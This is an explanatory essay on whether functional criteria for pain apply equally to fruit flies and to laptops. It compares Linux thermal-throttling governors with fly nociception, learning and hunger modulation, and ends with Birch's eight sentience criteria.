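# Feedback loops and pain: what insects and overheating computers show about functional criteria for sentience

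## Feedback, nociception and pain

Pain is an unpleasant experience of the kind that injury normally causes. People can report their pain, and biologists have little doubt that other mammals feel it too, but they disagree about insects. Since nobody can observe an animal's experience directly, most attempts to settle such cases rely on function, meaning what causes a state and what the state leads the animal to do. A functional criterion for sentience (the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad) depends on what a system does, regardless of what it is made of. Such criteria are attractive for insects, whose brains are very unlike human ones. They also seem to apply to machines.

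A fruit fly jumps away from damaging heat. When a laptop's processor gets too hot, the laptop slows it down to lower the temperature, a response called thermal throttling. Both the fly and the laptop detect a harmful condition and act to reduce it. If that is enough for being in pain, then the laptop is in pain as well as the fly.

### The parity argument

The likeness between the two supports a short argument:

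1. A fly detects harmful heat and acts to reduce its exposure.
2. A laptop detects harmful heat and acts to reduce it.
3. If responding to harm in this way makes one system a subject of pain, it makes every system that responds in this way a subject of pain.
4. So if the response makes the fly a subject of pain, it does the same for the laptop; and if it does not for the laptop, it does not for the fly.

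The conclusion is conditional, so it supports two valid arguments. Someone who thinks the fly's response makes it a subject of pain can conclude that an overheating laptop is in pain, while someone who thinks the laptop's response doesn't make it a subject of pain can conclude that the fly's doesn't either. Which argument persuades a reader will depend on whether that reader is surer about flies or about laptops.

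The philosopher John Danaher defends ethical behaviourism, the view that if a robot behaves in the same way as an animal that has moral status, people should assume that the robot has it too. Sharkey (2024), in *Could a robot feel pain?*, argues against this view because robots lack nervous systems and living bodies. Danaher's claim is about moral status, and about robots whose behaviour matches an animal's far more fully than a cooling routine does, so it does not commit him to saying that laptops feel pain. Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, reasons from machines to animals instead. She points to work in artificial intelligence which suggests that fairly simple circuits that use few resources can produce adaptive behaviour without experience, and she takes this as one reason among several to think insect pain unlikely.

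The denying version shows only that escaping from heat does not *make* the fly a subject of pain. The fly might still feel pain because of something else about it, so concluding that flies feel nothing requires the further premise that nothing else about a fly would be enough for pain. One can also reject the likeness between the two systems. "Detects harm and acts to reduce it" is a very general description, and a fuller account of either system may reveal a difference that matters.

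### Feedback, experience and the definition of pain

A negative feedback loop measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference, as a room thermostat does with temperature. If *T* is the measured temperature and *T*\* the target, a cooling controller calculates the error *e* = *T* − *T*\* and lowers *T* when *e* is positive. "Negative" means that the correction opposes the error and doesn't imply that the error feels bad. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the howl grows louder.

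Nociception is the detection of damaging or potentially damaging stimuli, together with the responses this triggers, whether or not the organism feels anything. In humans the detectors are nociceptors, sensory nerve endings that respond to extreme heat, strong pressure or harmful chemicals. Writers disagree about which systems have nociception. Adamo attributes some form of it to all organisms, including bacteria. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) restricts the word to activity in a nervous system, which excludes bacteria and laptops. The difference matters little, because nociception can occur without pain on both usages.

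Raja and Carr's paper describes how a task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), whose definition of pain the World Health Organization has adopted, revised that definition after four decades. Pain is now defined as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ...". The 1979 version ended with "or described in terms of such damage", and critics objected that this seemed to require speech. The task force first tried "perceived as such damage", but dropped it after hearing that it might exclude newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most animals, all groups the revision was meant to include.

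One of the notes accompanying the definition distinguishes pain from nociception and states that pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone. According to another (IASP, 2022), verbal description is only one of several behaviours that express pain, and a human or another animal that cannot communicate may still feel it. The notes do not mention machines. The phrase "resembling that associated with" ties pain to a kind of experience, so a being without tissue, such as a laptop, could in principle meet the definition despite its reference to "tissue damage". *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, by Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, treats this looseness as a defect because the definition requires a connection between pain and tissue damage but also allows cases that violate it. It matters more here that the definition centres on experience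 but offers no method for detecting it.

A system has experience if, in Thomas Nagel's standard phrase, there is something it is like to be that system. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. Looking at a grey wall has almost no valence, while a toothache feels very bad. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that have valence.

DeGrazia (2020), in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, uses "sentience" in this sense, which lets him ask whether insects might be conscious but not sentient, having experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Sharkey treats sentience and consciousness as the same thing, as is common. Proof that a bee has visual experience would therefore show that it is sentient in Sharkey's sense, but not necessarily in DeGrazia's.

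Pain is narrower than sentience. People with congenital analgesia, a rare genetic disorder, never feel pain, but Sharkey still counts them as sentient. They injure themselves repeatedly, partly because they do not rest or guard a damaged limb. These injuries are some of the clearest evidence of what pain ordinarily does for those who feel it, which is why function looks like a promising place to start.

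### Where nociception and pain come apart in humans

Humans are the only species in which researchers can compare a response to harm with the subject's report of what they felt. Adamo cites work on people with a completely severed spinal cord who still flex the ankle when an experimenter shocks the foot, but feel no pain.

Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues (2023), in *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes*, tested the same thing with heat. They aimed brief laser pulses at the feet and lower legs of 15 people with spinal cord injury and 12 people without, recorded activity in two leg muscles, and asked for a pain rating from 0 to 100 after each pulse. None of the six participants with a complete injury reported any pain from the laser. The reflex figures cover all 15 injured participants, including nine who had kept some function below the injury. On average,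 the injured participants reported less pain than the uninjured (about 2 to 5, depending on the site, compared with about 14 to 16), but their muscles responded to more of the pulses (roughly 16 to 21 per cent, compared with 2.5 to 4.3 per cent). Franz and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how much a pulse hurt and how often the leg responded.

Biurrun Manresa, Finnerup and colleagues (2014), in *Central sensitization in spinal cord injured humans assessed by reflex receptive fields*, gave shocks to eight sites on the sole of the foot in 15 volunteers with complete spinal cord injuries, then injected the foot with capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot. After the injection, weaker shocks triggered the withdrawal reflex, and shocks could trigger it from a larger area of skin. The same happened in uninjured volunteers. So the heightened protectiveness that follows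 an injury, which in daily life goes with soreness, can arise in the spinal cord without control from the brain.

These results establish that a person can withdraw from a harmful stimulus, and become temporarily readier to withdraw, without feeling pain. They come with two qualifications. The first is that "complete" is a clinical grade. *Identifying discomplete spinal lesions* (2021) explains that it means no sensation or movement in the lowest segments of the cord. Studies since the 1980s have found some surviving control from the brain in people who meet that standard, so some signals may cross an injury that doctors class as complete. The second qualification is philosophical. The person reports no pain, but those reports come from a brain that the injury has cut off from the lower cord, and the lower cord cannot report anything. Hardly anyone believes that the cord has feelings of its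 own, but the experiments assume this and do not show it.

The spinal cases are also weak evidence about animals with intact nervous systems. A fly's response to heat may or may not resemble a human spinal reflex, and even Adamo, who doubts that insects feel pain, describes their responses to damage as far more complex than a reflex. Recordings from intact human brains are more relevant. Adamo describes studies in which patients with electrodes inside the skull received painful laser pulses and moved as soon as they felt them. Activity in the amygdala and the insula, two regions that help to process harmful stimuli, began more than 120 milliseconds before the earliest movement. After allowing for the time a movement takes, the researchers concluded that this activity came before awareness. If they are right, a good deal of nociceptive processing can happen even in the brain before any pain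 is felt. However, the timing of a movement is an indirect measure of when a feeling starts, so this evidence is weaker than a person's report of feeling nothing.

People can also feel pain in a part of the body without nociception there. Three of the six people with complete injuries in Franz and colleagues' study had chronic nerve pain below the level of the injury, where the laser caused no pain. Phantom limb pain is a more familiar example. *Pain without presence* (Wu, Saini and colleagues, 2025) defines it as pain in an amputated limb and puts its frequency at about 64 per cent of amputees.

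Phantom pain may still depend on nociceptive signals, because severed nerves in the stump form tangles that fire spontaneously. *Peripheral nervous system origin of phantom limb pain* (2014) traces the pain mainly to activity in the dorsal root ganglia, clusters of sensory nerve cells beside the spinal cord. A dose of local anaesthetic weak enough to let other nerve impulses through, but strong enough to quiet those cells, suppressed the pain. Wu and colleagues attribute more of the pain to the brain, since nerve blocks do not abolish it in everyone, and they find no consensus on the mechanism. Phantom pain does show that a person can be in pain with no current damage in the place that hurts, but this is compatible with the weaker claim that pain is a state that damage *typically* causes.

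Pain asymbolia is much rarer. Neurologists have described it since the 1920s in people with certain kinds of brain damage, often including damage to the insula. These patients say that a pinprick hurts but do not mind it. Some smile, and many make little effort to pull away. In ordinary human pain, DeGrazia distinguishes a sensory system, which carries information about the location and strength of a harmful stimulus, from an affective system, which registers unpleasantness and motivates action, though he thinks the two are probably not entirely separate. In asymbolia, the sensory system seems to work while the affective system fails.

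Whether such patients are in pain depends on which part of the IASP's guidance one follows. According to the 1979 note, an experience that resembles pain but is not unpleasant should not be called pain. According to the 2020 notes, clinicians should respect a person's report of an experience as pain, and these patients do report pain. If pain is unpleasant by definition, as in the IASP's own wording, they have much of the sensation of pain without being in pain. The condition suggests that a being could register an injury, and even experience it, without the experience being bad. It is not an example of unfelt nociception, since the patients plainly feel something. The evidence comes from a small number of patients with brain damage and relies on their own reports.

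### What pain is and how to detect it

"Functional criterion" can mean two different things. A constitutive criterion states what pain *is*, for example that to be in pain is to be in a state that bodily damage typically causes and that typically drives its bearer to stop the damage. Functionalists about the mind hold views of this kind. An evidential marker is an observable feature that is evidence of pain but not what pain consists in. DeGrazia gives the example of a rat that endures an electric shock to reach water it badly needs. He counts this behaviour in favour of pain because it suggests that the rat weighs one need against another. He also accepts that a creature with complex unconscious processing could in principle show this and every other sign on his list without feeling anything.

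In February 2019 the philosophers Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea complained to the IASP's task force that the 1979 definition conflated what it is to be in pain with how to tell whether someone is. Raja and colleagues report that the three proposed defining pain by its similarity to the conscious experience that tissue damage typically causes, and listing its verbal, physiological, behavioural and neural signs separately. A definition can also mention function without making function sufficient for pain. Wright's 2011 definition, for example, describes pain as an unpleasant sensation that evolved to motivate behaviour which limits damage or helps recovery. A laptop would not meet this definition even if it had sensations, because laptops did not evolve.

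A single counterexample can refute a claim about what pain is, but it only weakens a claim about what indicates pain. A person with a severed spinal cord may withdraw a foot from harm and feel nothing (setting aside the possibility of feeling in the cord itself). This case is enough to refute the claim that pain simply is withdrawal from harm. It also makes withdrawal a less reliable marker of pain, though still a useful one.

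A feature *M* is a marker of pain, in the sense of being evidence for it, when it is more likely in a system that feels pain than in one that does not, or *P*(*M* | pain) > *P*(*M* | no pain). The ratio of the first probability to the second measures the strength of the evidence, and it can differ from one kind of system to another. Engineers fit thermal throttling to protect the chip and would do so whether or not chips could feel, so for a laptop the ratio is close to 1 and the throttling is hardly evidence of pain. For a fly, the ratio depends on the biological question of how likely evolution was to produce the same escape response in an animal without feeling.

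The parity argument therefore has its full force only against a constitutive criterion, on which pain consists in responding to harm. By that criterion, anything that responds to harm is in pain, regardless of who built it or how it evolved. Someone who treats the response as a marker of pain can consistently give it some weight in the fly and almost none in the laptop, but needs to explain why it is better evidence in the fly.

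## How a computer and a fly respond to heat

The parity argument relies on a short description of the laptop and the fly, but fuller ones exist. Engineers wrote and published the code that controls the computer's response to heat, so anyone can read exactly what it does. Biologists have worked out much of the fly's response by disabling genes and nerve cells one kind at a time.

### Thermal throttling in Linux

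Linux is a free operating system, and anyone can inspect the code of its kernel, the core program that manages the hardware. *Generic Thermal Sysfs driver How To* (Thomas and Zhang, 2008) describes the basic parts of the kernel's system for managing heat. A thermal zone is a part of the machine with a temperature sensor. A cooling device is anything that can lower the temperature, such as a fan, or the processor itself, which produces less heat when it runs more slowly. A trip point is a temperature at which the kernel should respond. A governor is the rule that turns temperature readings into an amount of cooling.

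Thomas and Zhang describe an example machine with one fan and one processor, currently at 37 °C. The fan has a trip point at 70 °C, the processor has one at 80 °C, and the machine also has a "critical" trip point at 100 °C. The processor's cooling states run from 0 (no slowing) to 8 (the most slowing).

The example uses a governor called step_wise, which is the kernel's default when the manufacturer has not chosen another. The code of the Linux kernel's *step_wise.c* (2012) follows a simple threshold rule:

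- At or above the trip point, with the temperature rising, add one step of cooling.
- At or above the trip point, with the temperature falling, remove one step but keep some cooling on.
- Below the trip point, with the temperature falling, go back to the minimum.
- Below the trip point, with the temperature rising, change nothing.

A processor at 82 °C that is still warming up therefore goes from state 0 to state 1, then to state 2 if the next reading is higher again, and so on up to 8. This is a crude negative feedback loop. The size of each step doesn't depend on how far the temperature is above the trip point, so a processor at 81 °C and one at 95 °C each go up one state.

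An overheating laptop shuts itself off through a separate mechanism from the one that throttles it. The step_wise governor skips the critical trip point, which other kernel code handles. According to the current *Generic Thermal Sysfs driver How To* in the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel first attempts an orderly power-off or reboot, depending on how the manufacturer has configured the machine. If that takes longer than a preset delay, the kernel forces the power-off or reboot, and if that also fails, it calls an emergency restart.

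The computer responds to the temperature its sensor reports, even if the chip's real temperature is different. Developers can replace the sensor reading with an invented one for testing. The Linux kernel documentation warns against leaving this option on in ordinary machines, because any program could then disable the thermal protection by supplying a stream of low temperatures. The chip would overheat even though the cooling routine was working as designed.

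### The power allocator

The kernel also contains a more refined governor, the power allocator, written at the chip designer ARM. It calculates a power allowance in milliwatts (mW), the most that the components in a thermal zone may draw until the next calculation. It is a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard design that engineers use for everything from ovens to aircraft. The Linux kernel documentation's *Power allocator governor tunables* gives the formula, which in slightly tidied notation is:

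allowed power = sustainable power + *k*ₚ·*e* + *k*ᵢ·(sum of past *e*) + *k*_d·(change in *e*)

Here *e* is the target temperature minus the measured temperature. This reverses the sign used in the previous section, so a negative *e* now means the chip is too hot. The *k*s are gains, fixed numbers that set how strongly each term counts.

Sustainable power is an estimate of how much heat the device can continuously get rid of at its target temperature. The documentation gives estimates of about 2,000 mW for a phone with a 4-inch screen and about 4,500 mW for a 10-inch tablet. When the chip is at its target temperature, *e* is zero, so the proportional term, *k*ₚ·*e*, is also zero. As the chip warms past the target, the term becomes negative and cuts the power allowance in proportion to the excess.

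The integral term, *k*ᵢ·(sum of past *e*), corrects errors that persist. If someone uses a tablet in a very hot room, the estimate of 4,500 mW may be too high, and with the proportional term alone, the chip could settle a few degrees above target. The integral term prevents this because the sum grows while the chip is too hot, which lowers the allowance until the temperature comes down. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Its gain is zero by default and the documentation recommends leaving it there, so in most devices it does nothing.

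The following numbers are illustrative. Let the target be 85 °C, the measured temperature 88 °C, the sustainable power 4,500 mW and the proportional gain 500 mW per degree, with the integral and derivative terms at zero. Then:

*e* = 85 − 88 = −3

allowed power = 4,500 + 500 × (−3) = 3,000 mW

The processor slows down until it draws no more than 3,000 mW, so it produces less heat. If it has cooled to 86 °C by the next reading, *e* is −1 and the allowance rises to 4,000 mW. At 85 °C, the allowance is back to 4,500 mW.

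The governor has a second trip point, the switch-on temperature, below which it places no limit on power. Above the target temperature, the default gain is the sustainable power divided by the gap between the target and the switch-on temperature, so a gain of 500 mW per degree (4,500 ÷ 9) corresponds to a switch-on temperature of 76 °C. Below the target, the default gain is twice as large. At 76 °C the formula therefore gives a limit of 4,500 + 1,000 × 9 = 13,500 mW, three times the sustainable power, although the governor never allocates more than the components can use. The limit falls in a straight line to 4,500 mW at 85 °C, then half as steeply to zero at 94 °C.

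Adding the integral term strengthens the response when the chip stays too hot. The term's default gain in the Linux kernel source code (2014) is a tenth of the gain used below the target, or about 100 mW per degree in this example. A chip that reached 88 °C and stayed there would get about 2,700 mW at the first step and about 2,400 mW at the second, because the sum of errors would go from −3 to −6.

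The governor then divides the allowance among the components that requested power. If the processor requests 4,000 mW and the graphics chip 2,000 mW, and they have equal weight, an allowance of 3,000 mW gives them 2,000 and 1,000 mW. The requests affect how the governor divides the total, but the total itself depends on temperature, so at 88 °C it is no higher for an important video call than for rendering a holiday film.

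The only record the loop keeps of its past between steps is the running sum of errors and the most recent error. It also stores settings such as the sustainable power, the two trip points and the weights of the components. When the temperature drops below the switch-on point, the code resets the sum and the most recent error to zero, so the loop keeps no record of the episode.

The loop never changes its target, switch-on temperature, gains or formula in response to what has happened to it. Given the same readings, a tablet that has overheated a thousand times throttles just as it did the first time. According to the kernel's documentation, a user or another program can overwrite the gains and the sustainable power, but the trip temperatures are read-only. The code recalculates the gains when someone enters a new figure for sustainable power.

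### The fly's heat sensors and its escape

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, like humans, detects damaging heat with nociceptors. In both species, these nerve cells use TRP channels, a family of proteins that form pores in the cell membrane. Heat opens the pore, charged particles flow into the cell, and the cell fires. The human channel TRPV1 responds to both heat and capsaicin. The fly relies mainly on a branch of the family called TRPA, which includes TRPA1 and the channel encoded by the gene *painless*.

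In the larva, the nociceptors are the class IV neurons, whose branches cover the entire body wall. They respond to harsh mechanical stimulation as well as to heat. A larva that touches something very hot bends into a C shape, rolls sideways and then crawls quickly away. According to *Nociceptive interneurons control modular motor pathways to promote escape behavior in Drosophila*, activity in the class IV neurons is both necessary and sufficient for this defensive behaviour. If experimenters silence the neurons, the larva does not defend itself properly, and if they activate them artificially, the larva responds defensively even without heat. The roll also protects larvae from parasitic wasps, so it is misleading to describe it as a way of controlling temperature.

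The temperature at which a larva starts to roll depends on how the heat reaches it. In the 2003 experiments that identified *painless*, larvae rolled when touched with a probe heated above 38 °C. Ohashi (2018), in *Genetic studies of hunger-driven reduction of behavioral responses to noxious heat*, cites later work in which water droplets above 29 °C triggered an escape response, and larvae with a defective *painless* gene responded at about 34 °C. Ohashi suggests that a droplet activates many nociceptors at once while a probe activates only a few. If so, the threshold depends on both the sensors and the circuit, and the larva does not store it as a single temperature.

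Part of that circuit is known. The nociceptors excite a second layer of neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's rough equivalent of a spinal cord, and these excite the "Goro" neurons that trigger the roll. *Descending control of nociception in insects?* (Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka, 2022) describes a side branch in which the second-layer neurons interact with serotonin-releasing neurons, which weaken the signal from the nociceptors. This is a negative feedback loop in the engineering sense, but it limits the strength of a nerve signal rather than the larva's temperature.

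The larval nociceptors belong to a group of sensory neurons that is among the few to survive metamorphosis, when most of the larva's body breaks down and an adult forms. Adults respond to heat differently, by jumping. Ohashi clipped the wings of male flies so that they could not fly off, placed them one at a time on a plate at a fixed temperature, and counted how many in each group of ten jumped within 30 seconds. Significantly more flies jumped at 44 °C and above than at 25 °C. Flies with a defective *painless* gene jumped less at 46 °C than normal flies did, but they still responded to the heat, so they must have other heat sensors.

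Ohashi also tested flies without heads. A decapitated fly can stand upright for hours, and on a plate at 25 °C it stood still. At 46 °C the headless flies did not jump, but they often tumbled over and got up again. Headless flies with a defective *painless* gene tumbled less, and adding a working copy restored the behaviour, which is good evidence that the tumbling is a response to heat and not just a loss of balance. The nerve cord can thus produce some reaction to heat by itself, much as the lower spinal cord does in people with complete injuries, but a coordinated jump requires the brain.

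### From the nerve cord to the brain

Signals about harm travel up to the fly's brain. *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, by Jones, Sustar and colleagues, reports that these pathways cause both a quick escape and an avoidance that continues afterwards. The brain regions that matter most here are the mushroom bodies, which serve mainly for learning, and the central complex, which serves mainly for navigation and choosing actions.

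Researchers usually study the mushroom bodies by giving flies an odour together with an electric shock. The flies then avoid the odour for hours or days, depending on the training. Each odour activates a small set of cells in the mushroom bodies, and the shock activates neurons that release dopamine there. When the dopamine arrives at about the same time as the odour signal, it weakens the connections from the odour-activated cells to output neurons that promote approach. This shifts the balance among the output neurons towards avoidance the next time the fly meets the odour. The dopamine neurons therefore act as a teaching signal. Heat can replace the shock in this training.

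Some dopamine neurons also affect the escape itself. In *Dopaminergic Modulation of Mushroom Body Output Neurons Mediates Nociception-Induced Escape in Drosophila*, Yang et al. aimed a laser at the underside of freely walking flies and timed how long each fly took to jump. Silencing certain groups of dopamine neurons or some of the mushroom bodies' output neurons delayed the jump, usually without slowing the flies' walking. One of the paper's reviewers found this intriguing because biologists had generally regarded the escape as largely a reflex, and the mushroom bodies are best known for their role in learning.

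It is less certain how the heat signal gets there. Yang and colleagues used a genetic technique that labels the cells receiving signals from a chosen set of neurons, and found dopamine neurons directly downstream of cells in which *painless* or the TRPA1 gene is active. But those genes are also active in many neurons inside the brain, including some in the mushroom bodies, so the labelling does not prove that the nociceptors of the legs or body connect directly to the dopamine neurons. The neurons that speed up the jump are also not simply the ones involved in learning avoidance, because silencing one of the best-known of those learning neurons had no effect on how soon the flies jumped.

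The fan-shaped body is a layered structure in the central complex of the fly's brain. In *Fan-Shaped Body Neurons in the Drosophila Brain* (2018), Hu and colleagues found that neurons in its lower layers respond to electric shock, while those in its upper layers do not. When they silenced the responsive neurons, flies became worse at avoiding both shock and heat. When they activated the same neurons artificially, flies moved away although nothing was harming them. Flies also learned to avoid an odour when it was paired with this activation instead of a shock. Gibbons and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody yet knew how these neurons connect to the nerve cord that moves the legs.

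### Sensitisation after injury

Injury makes flies more sensitive to heat, an effect called sensitisation. In 2009 Babcock and colleagues damaged the skin cells of larvae with ultraviolet light. The larvae then withdrew faster from harmful heat, and also from milder heat not normally considered harmful. Gibbons and colleagues report that the signalling molecules involved include tumour necrosis factor and a relative of the mammalian tachykinins, and that the same molecules take part in human sensitisation. In this case the change occurs at the nociceptors.

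Damage to a nerve has a longer-lasting effect. Khuong and colleagues (2019) amputated a leg from adult flies and found that the survivors became persistently hypersensitive to heat. This happened because the injury led to a loss of inhibition in the ventral nerve cord by GABA, a transmitter that normally makes other neurons less likely to fire. With less inhibition, weaker signals can trigger an escape. Tobacco hornworm caterpillars also become sensitised. They strike at the site of a pinch with their heads, and they strike faster and harder after repeated harmful stimulation.

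Gibbons and colleagues add that nobody knows whether the brain is involved in these changes. The capsaicin experiments on people with spinal injuries suggest that it need not be. Sensitisation shows that what happened to the fly earlier affects its response, but this could occur without the brain.

### How hunger changes the response

Hunger gives better evidence that the brain is involved. Ohashi deprived flies of food for 6, 12 or 18 hours and then put them on a plate at 44 °C. After 12 hours without food, flies jumped less often than fed flies. They also walked slightly more and climbed just as well, so they were not too weak to jump. Headless flies that had gone 12 hours without food before decapitation tumbled about as often as headless flies that had eaten. Ohashi concluded that hunger acts through the brain and does not dull the heat sensors in the legs.

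That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak in places. The comparison is between two different behaviours, jumping in intact flies and tumbling in headless ones, and hunger might affect only one of them for reasons unrelated to the sensors. Oddly, hunger also did not always affect jumping. Flies deprived of food for 6 or 18 hours later ate more than usual, so they were evidently hungry, yet they jumped as readily as fed flies. Ohashi suggests that other chemical signals take over by 18 hours but has no direct evidence of this.

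The effect of hunger involves leucokinin, a small signalling molecule that also helps to regulate feeding. When Ohashi silenced the neurons that produce leucokinin in adult flies, 12 hours without food no longer reduced their jumping. Removing leucokinin's receptor had the same result. Removing leucokinin itself only weakened the effect of hunger, so some other molecule probably acts on the receptor too. The journal article on the same work, *Leucokinin signaling regulates hunger-driven reduction of behavioral responses to noxious heat* (2018), draws the same conclusion about leucokinin and its receptor.

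The review *Thermosensation and Temperature Preference* describes experiments by Chiang and colleagues in which hungry flies avoided hot places more strongly than fed ones. One proposed explanation is that a starving fly saves energy by keeping its body cooler. Hunger seems to strengthen some of a fly's responses to heat and weaken others, so a single setting for heat sensitivity would not reproduce both effects.

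The most detailed account of how hunger affects flies' avoidance of harm comes from electric shock experiments. In *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (2026) put flies at one end of an arena with food at the other and an electrified strip in between. At 75 volts, about 70 per cent of flies starved for 24 hours crossed the strip within five minutes, but very few fed flies did. The starved flies also stayed back when there was no food to smell.

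Bodas and colleagues then traced the circuit. Shock activates about four neurons on each side of the brain, in the lower fan-shaped body. Flies crossed more readily when these neurons were silent, whether or not they were hungry. Hunger activates neurons that release leucokinin, which strengthens another group of neurons' response to the smell of food. That group suppresses the shock-sensitive neurons. Leucokinin alone did not excite that group, which explains why a starved fly ignores the shock only when it can smell food.

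This partly fits Ohashi's results. Both studies found that hunger acts through leucokinin. But Ohashi's hungry flies jumped less on a hot plate even with no food on it, while in the arena hunger made no difference without the smell of food. The studies used different stimuli (heat and shock), different periods without food and different measures of avoidance, so the circuit Bodas and colleagues found may not be the one that controls jumping from heat.

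This kind of control, called descending control, lets the brain strengthen or weaken the response to harm through neurons that run to the nerve cord. It is well established in mammals, and it explains why a soldier or an athlete may hardly react to an injury until the danger or the game is over. Gibbons and colleagues argue that insects probably have it too. Besides the hunger experiments, they cite flies that tolerate harmful stimuli to reach an odour they have learned to associate with sugar, and the jewel wasp, which stings a cockroach in the head so that it takes a stronger harmful stimulus to make the cockroach flee. Smell, taste and memory depend on the insect's brain, so if they alter the escape response, the brain must be sending a signal down to the nerve cord.

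Descending control in mammals depends heavily on opioids, but insects have no genes for opioid peptides or their receptors. Insects do have other peptides that might play this role, including leucokinin and drosulfakinin, which is related to a peptide involved in the mammalian system. When Gibbons and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2022, nobody had tested whether drosulfakinin affects nociception. Later experiments found that flies without drosulfakinin or its receptors are hypersensitive to harmful heat, and identified neurons through which it acts from the brain. These results strengthen the case for descending control in flies.

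### The two systems compared

Some of the similarities between the two systems are exact. In both, a sensor converts temperature into a signal, the signal passes a threshold, and the system responds in a way that reduces its exposure to heat. The response depends on the signal rather than on the heat itself. A false reading of 95 °C will make a cold chip throttle, and artificially activating a fly larva's nociceptors will make it roll without heat.

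The comparison is looser for set points. The power allocator has a target temperature, 85 °C in the example, and continually adjusts the allowance to keep the temperature close to it. A fly's jump at 44 °C is more like the step_wise governor's response to its threshold, or the emergency shutdown, because it happens when a limit is passed and doesn't serve to hold the fly at a particular temperature. Flies also seek out a preferred temperature, which is closer to what the power allocator does, but the escape response is the behaviour that invites comparison with pain.

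The governor's memory resembles a fly's in a limited way. The sum of past errors makes the governor respond more strongly when a chip stays hot, which looks a little like sensitisation. But the sum returns to zero once the chip has cooled, while a fly's sensitivity can outlast the injury that caused it. In the power allocator's formula, sensitisation would correspond to the overheating itself changing the gain *k*ₚ or the switch-on temperature, and the governor has no means of making such a change.

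A fly can learn to avoid an odour that has never harmed it because the odour once came with a shock. The governor has no equivalent of this associative learning. It responds to temperature and will never begin to throttle because a particular program has always made the chip overheat.

The governor and the fly's brain can both be described as taking account of other needs, but they do so differently. Hunger changes whether the fly responds to heat at all, whereas competing requests for power only affect how the governor divides an allowance that temperature has already fixed. This difference doesn't hold between all computers and all animals, because an engineer could easily write a governor that tolerated a higher temperature during a video call.

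| Feature | Computer with the power allocator | Fruit fly | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Temperature sensor that reports a number | Nociceptors with TRP channels, which respond to heat and, in the larva, to mechanical harm | Exact in that both turn heat into a signal; loose in what else they detect |
| Set point | One stored target temperature | A threshold for escape that varies with the kind of contact, injury and hunger | Loose |
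| Memory | Sum of past errors and latest error, both cleared when the chip cools | Sensitisation that outlasts the heat or injury; learned associations that last hours or days | Loose |
| Learning | None | Dopamine neurons change connections in the mushroom bodies, so that new cues trigger avoidance | No match |
| Modulation by other needs | Requests for power affect each component's share but not the total | Hunger reduces jumping from heat in some conditions, and leads flies to cross a shock barrier when they smell food | Loose |
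| Central integration | If several zones share a cooling device, the kernel applies the strongest cooling that any of them calls for | The brain combines signals of harm with smell, taste, hunger and past experience | Loose |
| Who or what set the target | Engineers, who chose it to protect the chip | Natural selection, with later adjustment by the fly's own injuries and state | Loose: both start with a limit they did not choose, but only the fly's changes with its history |

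## Tests for pain and how insects perform on them

Unlike the cooling code in a laptop, a fly learns from harm, stays sensitive after an injury and responds differently when it is hungry. Whether these differences matter depends on which features count as evidence of pain. Much of the recent research on insect pain uses a list of eight criteria that a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch wrote for the British government.

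### The eight criteria

In *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021), Birch, Burn and colleagues assessed octopuses, crabs and their relatives using criteria they meant to work for other animals too. They started from seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had published in 1991, but found some too narrow and others too easy to meet. One of the narrow criteria required receptors for opioids, although other chemicals might do the same job in invertebrates. One of the easy ones required only that an animal respond to harm in a way that avoids or minimises damage to its body, as a laptop does when it slows its processor to avoid overheating. Birch and colleagues objected that people pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel the pain, so the pain cannot cause the withdrawal.

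Their own list is as follows:

1. **Nociceptors.** The animal has receptors that respond to harmful stimuli. This rules out very little, and Birch and colleagues accept that an animal without feelings could easily meet it.
2. **Integrative brain regions.** Parts of the brain combine information from different senses. This rules out animals with no central nervous system, such as jellyfish.
3. **Connecting pathways.** Nerves link the nociceptors to those regions. This rules out the possibility that signals of harm go no further than a local reflex circuit.
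4. **Chemical modulation.** The animal's own neurotransmitters, or drugs such as painkillers and antidepressants, change its response to harm in the way one would expect if they relieved distress. This rules out a response that such chemicals cannot alter.
5. **Motivational trade-offs.** The animal weighs harm against reward on what appears to be a common scale of value. This rules out reflexes, including those that a second stimulus simply switches off, as happens in sea anemones.
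6. **Flexible self-protection.** The animal tends, guards, grooms or rubs the part that was harmed. This rules out general agitation, because the animal has to register where on its body the harm occurred.
7. **Associative learning.** The animal links harm to a neutral cue, or learns a new way to avoid it. This rules out sensitisation, which occurs even in jellyfish and sea anemones.
8. **Valuing painkillers when injured.** The injured animal learns to take a painkiller, prefers a place where it can get one, or gives up something else, such as food, to have it. Comparison with uninjured animals rules out a drug that the animal would take anyway.

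Birch and colleagues checked the list against two easy cases. Laboratory rats meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones do not convincingly meet any.

### From a checklist to a grade

Each of the eight criteria provides evidence of sentience, but Birch and colleagues say that none is conclusive by itself, and that one can conceive of an animal that shows any given set of such signs without being sentient.

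For each criterion, they rate their confidence that a group of animals meets it. "Very high" means that the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" means that they are convinced but some doubt remains. Only these two ratings count towards the total. A low rating means that the evidence is thin or poor, and does not mean that the animal probably lacks the feature. The total then gives a grade:

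- 7 or 8 criteria: very strong evidence of sentience
- 5 or 6: strong evidence
- 3 or 4: substantial evidence
- 2: some evidence
- 0 or 1: sentience unknown or unlikely

Octopuses met seven criteria and true crabs met five. Penaeid shrimps, which people farm commercially, met only one, largely because hardly anyone had studied them.

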